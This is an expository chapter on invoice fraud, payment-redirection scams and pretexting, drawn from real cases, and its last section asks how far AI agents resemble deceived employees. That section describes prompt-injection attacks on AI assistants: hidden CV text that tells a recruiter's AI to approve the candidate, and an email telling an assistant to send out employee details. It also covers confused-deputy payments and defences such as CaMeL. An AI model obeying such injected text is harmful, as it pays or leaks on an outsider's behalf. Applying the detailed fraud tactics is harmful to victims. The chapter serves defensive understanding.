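Asking examiners for their largest case raises the typical loss reported. An examiner who had investigated five frauds, with losses of $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $60,000 and $300,000, would report the $300,000 case, although the median loss was $20,000. The distortion is serious because 59% of the examiners had investigated at least six cases in the previous two years. The $104,000 figure describes the big cases in examiners' files, and the typical theft by an employee is probably much smaller.

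The effect on duration is harder to predict. A clerk who steals once and stops may never be caught, and leaving out such thefts makes the typical fraud look longer than it is. Frauds that are still running are also left out, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which omission matters more, so the 12-month figure should be treated only as the time it took to detect the frauds that examiners reported.

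The figures on concealment have a similar limit, because they cover only frauds that were eventually detected. If false documents work better than other methods, more of the frauds that rely on them will stay hidden, and their true share will be higher than 39%. ACFE published six editions of its study between 1996 and 2010, while Crundwell was stealing from Dixon, and none of them could have included her because she had not yet been caught.

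## Invoice fraud by outsiders

Rita Crundwell could sign Dixon's cheques herself, but an outsider has to send a document that leads an honest employee to make the payment. There are three ways to do this. A fraudster can bill for something nobody supplied. A real supplier can charge too much for real work, or charge for it twice. Or an impostor can redirect the payment for a genuine bill to another bank account.

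The three-way match protects much better against some of these frauds than others. The table shows what the pump firm's payables clerk would find.

| Fraud | Purchase order | Receiving report | Bank account on file | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill for something nobody supplied | None | None | The fraudster's, if staff add the "supplier" | A clerk who looks for the order |
| Overcharge for goods | Shows a lower price or quantity | Shows the true count, if someone counted | Correct | The clerk, from the mismatch |
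| Overcharge for services | Often shows only a rate or a ceiling | None | Correct | Someone who watched the work |
| Second bill for the same goods | Matches | Matches | Correct | A clerk who checks what the firm has already paid |
| Genuine bill, changed bank account | Matches | Matches | The fraudster's | The supplier, when no money comes |

### Bills for things nobody supplied

An invoice for something nobody ordered has no matching purchase order, so the fraud depends on the kinds of bills that staff pay without looking for one, such as subscriptions and small repairs. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns small businesses about unexpected invoices for tech support, domain registration (the fee for keeping a web address) and search engine optimization (work to move a website up the search results). Some carry the name of a well-known company. Others are marked "past due",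 which makes it look as if a colleague made the purchase and forgot to pay.

A clerk who doubts an invoice will probably wonder who ordered the goods, and some fraudsters prepare an answer. Don't Mess With Taxes' *FTC issues $11.6 million in refunds to ‘unvoice’ scam victims* describes callers who rang businesses about a supposed earlier order or a free sample and asked for the employee's name. They then sent an invoice for goods such as light bulbs or cleaning products, with that employee listed as the buyer. The person who paid the bills saw a familiar name and typically sent a cheque. The name satisfied the only check that staff made, but it would not have helped the fraudsters in an office that insisted on a purchase order.

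According to Beaufort County Government's *Scam Alert* (2025), fraudsters in North Carolina used public documents to write invoices with official branding and the names of real employees. They emailed the invoices to people involved in construction projects and permit applications. Someone who has applied for a permit expects to pay the county a fee, so the false bill fits into a transaction already under way.

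### Real suppliers who bill too much

Suppose the seal supplier sends the pump firm 60 seals and bills for 70. The match catches this if the storekeeper counted the seals. A smaller overcharge may get through, because investigating every difference of a few dollars would cost the firm more in the clerk's time than it saved. If the pump firm ignores differences of up to 2%, the supplier can add $168 to the $8,400 bill without being questioned.

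The supplier could also send the $8,400 invoice again a month later under a new number. The order and the receiving report still show 60 seals, so the second invoice matches as well as the first did. The clerk will stop it only if the firm closes each order after paying for it. Honest suppliers also resend invoices when they think the first one got lost, so a second copy isn't unusual.

A dishonest supplier can overbill for services much more easily than for goods. A mechanic who spends 30 hours on a repair and bills for 40, at $90 an hour, collects $900 too much, and the repaired pump looks the same either way. Nobody can recount the hours a week later, as a storekeeper could recount a box of seals. The purchase order is little help, because the buyer often cannot know in advance how long a repair will take and so approves an hourly rate or a ceiling instead of a fixed number of hours.

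The contractor EMCOR Facilities Services hired Gregory Rehberg's company to repair Postal Service buildings in five states. Rehberg overbilled by nearly $739,000 through falsified invoices, according to USPS (2025), and received a year in prison. The subcontracting probably put more distance between the people who saw the repairs and the people who paid for them.

It is also easier to bill for a service that nobody performed. April Thompson sent more than 400 fraudulent invoices to Forest Investment Associates, an Atlanta firm that advises on timberland, for work her husband supposedly did. 11Alive reports that the invoices came to over $4 million between 2011 and 2019. She never worked for the firm, but the US attorney spoke of "insider knowledge", so the couple were not complete strangers to it. The services in the FTC's examples are also hard to check, since nobody can tell by looking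 at a website whether someone optimized it last month.

Outsiders can also bill for goods they never supplied. Goods that people use up immediately are as hard to count afterward as hours of work. Roland Sagun Torres, a Las Vegas business owner, collected $712,000 from a Nevada hospital for products he never provided, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His false invoices used the names of at least 100 patients and doctors. A bill that names a patient implies that the hospital has already used the product, which may be why nobody expected to find it on a shelf.

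### Keeping each bill small

The pump firm's approval limits apply to each invoice separately, so an outsider can avoid stricter approval by splitting the amount. A fraudster who sends one bill of $11,400 for a year of imaginary pump testing has to get it past the owner. Twelve monthly bills of $950 bring in the same money, but only the clerk sees them, and no step in the procedure adds them up.

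Splitting the amount has a drawback for the fraudster, because each bill is another chance for someone to ask a question. Suppose the owner would question half of all false bills for $11,400. Twelve bills for $950 each are then safer as long as the clerk questions fewer than about one in 18 of them. Even if the clerk objects to the eighth, the fraudster already has $6,650 from the first seven.

Unlike employees, outsiders usually don't know these limits and have to guess that small sums attract less attention. One approach is to send small bills to many victims. ABC30 reported that postal inspectors accused one man of sending more than 77,000 false invoices. An elementary school paid one for just over $600. Debbie Pontoriero, an educator there, explained that the supplier's name was familiar and the bill was for less than a thousand dollars, so "it really got overlooked". If one recipient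 in a hundred paid $600, 77,000 invoices would bring in $462,000.

Thompson, by contrast, billed a single victim about once a week for eight years, at roughly $10,000 per invoice. This pattern is consistent with staying under an approval limit, but also with making each bill look like an ordinary week's work.

### A genuine bill with a new bank account

Fraudsters can steal large amounts when the debt is real, because managers expect the payment and have good reason to approve it. The fraudster only has to change where it goes. The North Carolina State Treasurer (2016) warned local governments about impostors who asked to change suppliers' payment details and seemed to favour larger governments and larger payments. The impostors had tax numbers and even copies of the governments' own change forms. The Treasurer cited a theft from a very large construction project and advised governments to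 contact the supplier directly.

Two years later it happened to Cabarrus County, in the same state. The county was paying for a new high school, and in January 2018 it had set up electronic payments to the general contractor, Branch and Associates. Cornelius Today's *Cabarrus County government targeted in social engineering scam* (2019) includes the county's timeline of what followed.

On November 27, 2018, someone posing as the contractor's representative emailed the county's school district and asked to change the bank account. The district replied, and the impostor then corresponded with the county government. Employees there followed their procedure, which included asking for a signed form and signed bank documents. The impostor supplied the paperwork on December 4 and waited for the next payment.

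The county sent $2,504,601 on December 21. It owed the money, and its records showed a payment to the right contractor. On January 8, 2019, the real Branch and Associates emailed the school district and phoned the county to ask about a missed payment. County staff found that the transfer had cleared in December. By then 42 days had passed since the thieves' first email and 18 since the payment, and the thieves had moved much of the money through a series of other accounts.

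The form and the bank documents were useless as checks because both came from the person who wanted the change. Dixon's auditors made a similar mistake when they compared Crundwell's payments with invoices she had written herself. Asking the same person for a second document makes the procedure look more thorough, but it gives the clerk almost no evidence of who owns the account. The county's technicians found no breach of its computer systems, so the impostor seems to have needed only email and convincing paperwork. An AI agent following the county's procedure would have relied on the same documents.

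Bank of America, which held the receiving account, froze $776,518, or about 31% of the payment. The county still owed its contractor the full amount. It covered the missing $1,728,083 with $75,000 from its insurer and the rest from its reserves.

A bank can flag the fraud before the supplier does. The Baltimore Banner reported that a bank flagged a payment from the city of Baltimore because the company's name did not match the account holder's. A city official said that employees had broken no policy and that the impostor had submitted all the proper documents.

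In an earlier Baltimore case, the receiving bank flagged a transfer as fraudulent and returned the money. The impostor then asked the city to switch to another bank and supplied a letter and a voided cheque. Someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer also phoned the finance department. The city paid $376,213 two days after the request, according to CBS News. The returned payment should have made staff more suspicious of the new request, but they may have seen it as a banking problem that the new account would solve.

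### The fraud against Facebook and Google

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian computer manufacturer. He opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*. A bank would not have stopped him by comparing the payee's name with the account holder's, because the two would have matched.

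Between 2013 and 2015, people posing as a manufacturer's staff emailed employees of two US internet companies that regularly did multimillion-dollar business with it. They told the employees to send payments owed to the manufacturer to accounts in Latvia and Cyprus, and the companies wired more than $120 million. Prosecutors did not name the companies or the manufacturer, but Roberts (2017), in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam*, identified them as Facebook, Google and Quanta Computer of Taiwan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man involved in scheme that bilked Facebook and Google* (2019), a person familiar with the case put the amounts at about $23 million from Google in 2013 and $98 million from Facebook in 2015.

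In the Justice Department's account, the companies owed real debts for legitimate goods. Roberts describes forged invoices that tricked them into paying for computer supplies, which could suggest that the goods never existed. The scheme did include forged invoices, contracts and letters, but they were meant to explain to any bank that asked why such large sums were passing through the Latvian company's accounts. They carried false company stamps and what appeared to be the signatures of the victims' executives. The fraud therefore had to get past both the companies' procedure for paying suppliers and the banks' scrutiny of large transfers.

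Rimasauskas's exact role is not entirely clear, although the Justice Department's press releases describe him as orchestrating the scheme. When he pleaded guilty to wire fraud in March 2019, he admitted posing as a Quanta employee and signing fake contracts. But he told the judge that he was not sure why the companies had paid, because others had asked him to open the accounts. A prosecutor confirmed that the government did not accuse him of directly persuading the companies to pay, and said that he "created the infrastructure". Prosecutors also referred to unnamed accomplices.

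The companies got most of their money back. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million* credits quick action by the companies and their banks with helping to recover much of it. Google said it had recovered its funds, and Facebook said it had recovered most of its funds soon after the theft. In December 2019 the judge sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution.

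### Business email compromise in the FBI's figures

The frauds against Cabarrus County, Facebook and Google were business email compromise, which the FBI defines as a scam against businesses or individuals who work with suppliers or regularly send wire transfers. Fraudsters compromise email accounts, phone numbers or online meetings by deceiving people or breaking into computers, then use them to transfer money without authorization. They may not need to take over a real mailbox. More than half of respondents to an Association for Financial Professionals survey reported emails from addresses that differed from a genuine one by only a letter or two, according to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026).

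The table gives the FBI's figures for the last three years. The averages in the last column are the losses divided by the complaints.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2,946,830,270 | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2,770,151,146 | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3,046,598,558 | $123,000 |

In 2025, business email compromise made up 2.5% of the internet crime complaints the FBI received but 15% of the losses, the largest share after investment fraud. Complaints about business email compromise rose 16% from the year before and losses rose 10%, so the average loss fell. The thefts may be getting smaller, or more victims of small thefts may be reporting them.

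Reported losses leave out victims who stay silent, and as CyberScoop points out, nobody knows how many do. Companies have reasons to stay silent, and neither Facebook nor Google had mentioned the fraud in its public filings when Roberts named them. In the survey that Nacha describes, 74% of organizations experienced business email compromise in 2025, up from 63% in 2024. Many of those cases were probably failed attempts, so we can't use the survey to work out how much the FBI's total leaves out.

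The $3 billion also doesn't measure invoice fraud, because it leaves out the repair contractor who pads a bill and the stranger who mails a false one, neither of whom compromises anyone's communications. It does include losses by people buying property. In March 2025, for example, an older person in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving false payment instructions that seemed to come from a title company, which handles the paperwork and money in a property sale.

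That victim's complaint later helped the city of Portland, Oregon. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025) that someone posing as an employee of a city contractor gained access to a payment system and changed the contractor's bank details. The city's payment went to the same account that had received the Missouri money. The FBI had already asked the bank to freeze that account, so the money was still there, and agents seized $6,748,680.

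In 2025, the FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money took on 3,900 cases across all types of fraud. It froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. Victims in general probably recover a smaller share, because many report too late or not at all.

Only 135 of the business email compromise complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $30 million, or 1%, of the losses. But these figures depend on victims knowing that the fraudster used AI. They might recognize a cloned voice once they learn of the fraud, but a well-written email about a change of bank account gives little sign of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

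## Pretexting: a false situation that makes a request look normal

The impostors who deceived Cabarrus County and Baltimore gave false names and claimed that a supplier was changing banks, which made a request to change its payment details seem normal. A pretext is an invented situation or identity that makes a request seem normal, and pretexting means using one to obtain money, information or access. In Britain it is also called blagging.

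### Phishing, impersonation and bribery

Phishing usually means sending deceptive messages, often to thousands of people, to get them to click a link or type in a password. Many of these messages contain a pretext, such as a parcel that a courier could not deliver. The story doesn't have to be very convincing, because the attacker needs only a few careless people among thousands. A pretexter more often works on one person at a time, by phone, by email or face to face, and fits the story to that person's job.

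Pretexting often involves impersonation but doesn't require it. Suppose a real employee of the seal supplier phones the pump firm and asks for a list of everything it bought last year, saying an auditor needs it. If there is no auditor and the employee wants the list for a rival business, the situation is false even though the caller's identity is real. A false identity achieves little without a plausible situation. For example, a stranger who claims to be the supplier's finance director and asks for the pump firm's banking password has not explained why a supplier would need it.

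An employee who takes a bribe knows the request is improper, while the target of a pretext thinks it is part of the job. A deceived employee therefore has no reason to hide what happened and will use a good check if the employer provides one, whereas a bribed employee will try to get around it.

### The parts of a pretext

Suppose a stranger wants to know when the pump firm will next pay its seal supplier. The stranger phones the payables clerk and claims to work in the supplier's accounts office. The caller says the office is closing its books for the month, mentions the $8,400 invoice for 60 seals, and asks for the payment date.

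The clerk recognizes the role because people from suppliers' accounts offices call every week, and the clerk knows what they usually want. Some roles also carry authority, so refusing a request seems rude or risky.

The reason also fits the clerk's duties. Suppliers do close their books each month, and payables clerks answer questions about unpaid bills as part of their job, so the clerk does not have to wonder why a stranger cares about the date.

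The caller seems to have inside knowledge because they know the invoice amount, but they could have learned it from a discarded document or from an earlier call to someone else at the firm. A pretexter can build up a story this way, asking the receptionist for the finance manager's name and then using it to sound familiar to the clerk.

Finally, the clerk is authorized to grant the request. If the caller asked for a higher credit limit, the clerk would have to involve the finance manager, who might question it. Sharing the payment date seems harmless and usually is. But the caller could use it for fraud, such as by sending a false change of bank details the day before, and the clerk's procedure includes no check on how the caller will use the date.

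### A drug order by telephone

In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on this kind of request. A stranger phoned 22 hospital nurses on night duty and gave them an order. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the procedure.

The caller introduced himself as Dr Smith, a doctor none of the nurses had met. He asked the nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but he then told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient, Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorization when he arrived in about ten minutes.

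Astroten was a harmless placebo the researchers had invented. A hidden observer stopped each nurse who started toward the patient with it, so nobody received any. The nurses did not know they were in an experiment.

A careful nurse had several grounds for refusing the order. The caller was unknown, hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone instruction, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and the dose was twice the stated maximum. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses began to carry it out. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

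Hofling and colleagues also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Of these 33, 31 said they would refuse. The contrast with how nurses acted in the experiment suggests that professionals' confidence in their own resistance is a poor guide to what they will do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because most respondents were students and none of them faced pressure from an impatient doctor on the phone.

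The order broke written rules, but for some of the nurses it was still close to procedural camouflage, because only the checks that people actually carry out count. Interviews after the calls give some idea of what these were. The nurses said that doctors habitually gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused, so the ban on such orders was not much of a check. About half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed the overdose, so for them the label was not a check either.

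The other half noticed the discrepancy but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A good pretext can therefore help a request avoid a check and also supply an innocent explanation when a check finds a problem. These accounts need some caution, since nurses who have just learned of the deception may prefer to say they hadn't noticed the dose.

A later survey suggests why posing as a doctor is so useful to a pretexter. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order. Both groups saw doctors' power mainly as legitimate authority, but the nurses who complied held the doctor more responsible for possible harm to the patient. Because the survey relied on memory, these nurses may have shifted the responsibility to the doctor only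 afterward.

### When nurses knew the drug and could ask colleagues

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment with a very different result. They phoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor they knew, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the drug. *Can the Power of Authority be Used to Improve Behaviour?* (2021), an article in the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog, reports that the other 16 all tried to check whether the order was correct.

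| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the caller gave | A doctor the nurses had never met | A real doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Invented for the experiment | Valium |
| Help from colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses could consult freely |
| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Both samples are small, but if the nurses in the two studies had been equally likely to comply, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. The contrast shows that nurses' compliance depends on the situation, so the 95% figure does not measure a fixed tendency to obey doctors.

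Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their result does not show which one mattered. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the opportunity to discuss decisions with others, but a nurse who knows Valium can judge the dose without asking anybody. A familiar doctor's name might make an order more believable, or it might make the order easier to check because the nurse knows how to reach the doctor. The studies also appeared eleven years apart, and hospital practice may have changed in the meantime. To separate the effects of the three changes, researchers would need to test all eight combinations of them, which would take 160 nurses at 20 per combination.

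Having colleagues present may not be enough to stop people from following a wrong order. Simply Psychology cites a newer study, by Delaloye and colleagues in 2020, in which 48 teams treated a simulated emergency in a child. An actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order, and 24 of the teams followed it. Teams whose members challenged one another poorly were more likely to follow the order, so the presence of colleagues may matter less than whether anyone speaks up.

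It is also hard to get people to speak up. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), students assisted an actor playing a senior doctor who dangerously persisted in trying to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. About two weeks earlier, the students had practised in class how to speak up for patients. Some also wrote beforehand about the harm a student's silence can cause and what they would do to prevent it. Of the 59 students, 21 still did not directly challenge the doctor, and the writing exercise made no significant difference. The experiment bears on pretexting only indirectly, because it measured whether students would object to a doctor's own mistake, not whether they would obey a caller.

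The two nurse studies suggest that an office employee is probably easier to deceive when a request concerns something unfamiliar and nobody is there to ask. A pretexter can try to create both conditions by inventing an unusual transaction and giving the employee a reason to keep it secret or to hurry.

### Hewlett-Packard and the telephone records

In January 2006 the technology news site CNET used leaked information in an article about the long-term strategy of Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker. The chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, wanted to know which member of the board was talking to reporters. At her request, the company's general counsel hired outside security experts, who recruited private investigators.

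The investigators obtained the telephone records of Hewlett-Packard directors and nine journalists by posing as them. Some of the journalists worked for CNET, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. The records listed the numbers each person called, though not what was said, and a director's calls to a reporter would have been a strong clue.

Posing as the customer needed little invention, because customers often ask about their own calls and phone company staff are there to answer them. Proving the identity is the difficult part. When a phone company asks for an address or part of an identity number, it tests whether the caller knows facts about the customer, and private investigators find out such facts for a living.

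Phone companies also had less reason than the pump firm to check carefully. The pump firm loses $8,400 if it pays the wrong account, but when a phone company gives records to an impostor, most of the harm falls on the customer whose privacy it has breached. A company that weighs the cost of a check only against its own expected losses will therefore check too little, even if it calculates those losses correctly.

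Copying a record also leaves the original in place. Cabarrus County's contractor noticed within weeks that its money had not arrived. But when someone copies a journalist's call list, the journalist's phone service and bill don't change, so they may have no reason to complain until someone else reveals the deception.

*Newsweek* made the investigation public on September 5, 2006, and Dunn resigned later that month. In October California's attorney general charged her with four felonies, but a judge dismissed the charges in March 2007. Federal law already prohibited pretexting for financial records. After the investigation became public, Congress also prohibited it for telephone records, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The person who answers the phone still has to work out who is calling, even though the law makes pretexting riskier for the caller.

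### The video call at Arup

The phone companies' staff apparently suspected nothing. In the theft from Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, the employee did suspect fraud, but the fraudsters allayed the suspicion.

In January 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The email concerned a "confidential transaction", according to Gangcuangco in *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*. The employee thought it might be phishing. This fits truth-default theory, which predicts that a trigger, such as an odd request, will raise doubt.

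The employee then joined a video conference with deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI, of the chief financial officer and several other people from the company. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) recounts that they looked and sounded like colleagues the employee recognized, and the employee stopped doubting the email. Baron Chan Shun-ching, a Hong Kong police officer, said that everyone the employee saw was fake. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup later confirmed the fraudsters had used "fake voices and images".

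The employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, according to the design magazine Dezeen. The transfers totaled HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), an average of US$1.7 million each.

The fraud had all the parts of a pretext. A finance employee expects to follow the chief financial officer's instructions. A confidential deal explained the unusual instruction and probably discouraged the employee from mentioning it to others. The familiar faces and voices served as inside knowledge, and the employee had the authority to send the money. Arup has more than 18,000 staff in 34 offices (Fortune, 2024), so a video call is an ordinary way for someone in Hong Kong to speak to an executive in Britain.

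The call reasonably felt like an independent check because it used a different medium from the email, it was live, and several people took part. A few years earlier, it would have been strong evidence that the email was genuine. Suppose the employee was 90% sure that the email was fraudulent, and only one fraudster in 1,000 could stage a convincing call with familiar colleagues. A convincing call would then reduce the chance of fraud to about 1%.

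That reasoning fails once fraudsters can make good imitations. A fraudster who holds a video call has presumably prepared the fakes already, so the call will look right whether or not the request is genuine. The employee therefore learns nothing from the call, and the chance of fraud is still 90%.

The number of people on the call made this harder to see. If four real colleagues each had a one-in-ten chance of going along with a false request, and they judged it separately, all four would go along only once in 10,000 times. But the fraudsters had produced every face, so four colleagues were no better evidence than one. Cabarrus County had the same problem when an impostor supplied both the signed form and the bank documents. People have also tried forged paperwork on an AI agent running a shop.

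The call resembled the consultation open to Rank and Jacobson's nurses, but the nurses could choose which colleagues to ask, while at Arup the fraudsters chose who would be on the call. A channel for confirming a request is independent only if the requester does not control it, and switching from email to video does not ensure that.

The employee eventually raised the matter with Arup's headquarters and learned that the transaction was false. The video call had seemed to settle much the same question, but this time the employee asked people the fraudsters had not supplied. Hong Kong police received a report on January 29, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), and by then all 15 transfers had gone through.

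## Are AI agents like deceived employees?

An AI agent that handles invoices reads the same emails and attachments as the payables clerk it replaces, so messages that deceive clerks may well work on agents. Security specialists use the term social engineering for manipulating people into giving up money, information or access, and some now apply it to attacks on AI agents. Their argument is an analogy with four premises:

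1. Agents accept steps from third parties as part of their work.
2. Agents often cannot observe the facts behind a document.
3. Agents hold authority that the third party lacks.
4. Harmful steps are rare among honest ones.

If the analogy holds, harmful steps that fit the workflow will succeed where crude commands fail.

These premises describe the agent's situation and don't require it to think or feel like a clerk. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) makes the stronger claim that agents that browse the web "inherit the same cognitive blind spots" as people. That is hard to defend, because an agent doesn't tire in the afternoon or fear a boss, while Hofling's nurses acted partly from fear of annoying a doctor. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, avoids the assumption by treating authority and obligation as cues whose effect on an agent researchers have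 to measure. In tests of one small model, a claimed title had no observed effect, while an appeal to an earlier agreement had a large effect. In the trials about permission, though, the agent made the unauthorized request every time even without the title, so the title could not have raised the rate.

Similar results from people and AI agents would not prove that their psychology is similar. *SusBench* (2025) tested both on dark patterns, website designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. People avoided 67.5% of them and the best agent avoided 68.3%, but they may have fallen for the rest for different reasons.

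### Where agents differ from clerks

Much of an agent's work is following steps that outsiders wrote. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, point out that skill files, stored memory and exchanges with third parties all contain instructions by design. But a clerk knows who may give orders, and an agent may obey text that no clerk would take for an order. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. A human recruiter who found the text would not feel bound by it. Comparing agents to deceived employees therefore understates the risk from crude commands, at least for models not trained to resist them.

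Training can also make an agent too obliging. *Project Vend* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in the company's office. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

Neither a clerk nor an agent can tell from an invoice whether anyone tested a pump, but an agent can compare far more records than a clerk has time for. The pump firm was right not to make 3,000 phone calls at $6 each, but if an agent can compare each invoice with all the earlier ones for 10 cents, checking all 3,000 would cost $300 a year. The agent would catch a second bill for the same seals, and it could add up the twelve monthly bills of $950. Agents could therefore end the kinds of camouflage that work only because checking costs too much.

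But AI agents don't reliably make these checks unprompted. He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *SEA* and found that each checked fewer than a third of the claims it had occasion to check. Anthropic got better results from Claudius by making it research prices and delivery times before it answered customers. But if a thief's account number is already in all the firm's records, comparing those records won't reveal who owns the account.

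The firm decides how much authority an agent holds. An employee's login usually covers a whole job, but software can let an agent pay one invoice and withdraw the permission a minute later. An outsider who misleads an agent with authority to pay doesn't need a stolen password, because the agent uses its own credential and identity checks find nothing wrong. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) classes such payments as first-party fraud, in which the authorized party causes the loss. To limit the danger, David C cites the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this would stop the pump firm's agent from queuing a payment once it had opened an invoice, because the supplier has no access to the firm's bank account.

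Harmful text does seem rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. They looked for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so the count leaves out injections that read like ordinary business text. The rate in a company's inbox may also be much higher, because thieves choose whom to email.

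The rarity of fraud probably affects agents less directly than people. A clerk who has seen thousands of honest invoices comes to expect another, while an agent may start each task with no memory of the last. But suppose one invoice in 3,000 is false and the agent wrongly questions 1% of the honest ones. Staff will then look into about 30 honest invoices for each false one, and they will be tempted to tell the agent to ask less often.

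Agents are more vulnerable than clerks in one respect, because many firms use copies of the same model. A fraudster can try to deceive a particular clerk only a few times before arousing suspicion, but can practice in private on the model the victim uses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model keep rewriting emails until an AI email assistant acted on them. Most of the best emails also worked on other companies' models.

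### OpenAI's case for the analogy

OpenAI came to the analogy through attacks on its own products, and reports that the most effective ones increasingly use social engineering tactics. In an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about a company's restructuring. Among several ordinary tasks, it contained an instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to send an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. The user's request helped the attacker because looking up an employee's details seemed to be part of the task.

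Some companies put a filter between the agent and outside text to block malicious input. OpenAI argues that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. Even people recognize lies little better than chance.

OpenAI therefore wants to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. It advises developers to build the controls that should apply to a human employee in the same situation. ChatGPT, for example, has a safeguard that detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, and either requires the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. This can work even if nobody has recognized the deception.

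The company also expects a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. The evidence is mixed. In He and colleagues' Chinese-language tests, attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6 (16.9%) and most often against a much smaller model (84.3%). But *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that greater capability did not necessarily protect agents against dark patterns.

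Intelligence should help most when a deception leaves a clue, such as an invoice unlike the supplier's usual ones, and much less when a false request and a true one would produce the same documents. Even a brilliant clerk in Cabarrus County would have had to phone the contractor to learn who owned the new account, though such a clerk might have been more likely to call.

### The confused deputy

A rival view is that AI agents fail because they use their principal's authority on an outsider's behalf and receive data and instructions mixed together, not because they are deceived. Its proposed remedy is to redesign the system surrounding the model rather than rely on the model to detect lies.

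Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the company directory that held the billing records, because it recorded usage statistics there. When one customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, that permission let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

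The compiler had no beliefs, so nobody deceived it in a psychological sense. It had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. Hardy considered having it check file names, but a list of forbidden names would have been incomplete and might have blocked legitimate requests. His remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write there.

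A payables agent can misuse authority in much the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent only to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One of the emails is from a stranger requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without telling it that the user only authorized reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays, because it cannot trace the request back to the stranger's email.

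David C argues that language models make the problem worse. SQL injection was once a common attack on databases, in which text an attacker types into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The best protection is then ordinary software that limits the model's actions regardless of what it reads. If the remaining risk is too high, the organization may need to keep language models out of the job.

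### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the agent's work between two models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A privileged model sees the principal's request but no outside content, and writes a program for the steps to take. A quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools, and can only return values for the program to use.

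Suppose the finance manager asks such an agent to pay the seal supplier's invoice if it matches the order. The program might run as follows:

1. Fetch the invoice.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the quantity and price.
3. Compare them with the purchase order and the receiving report.
4. Look up the supplier's account number in the vendor master file.
5. If everything matches, queue the payment.

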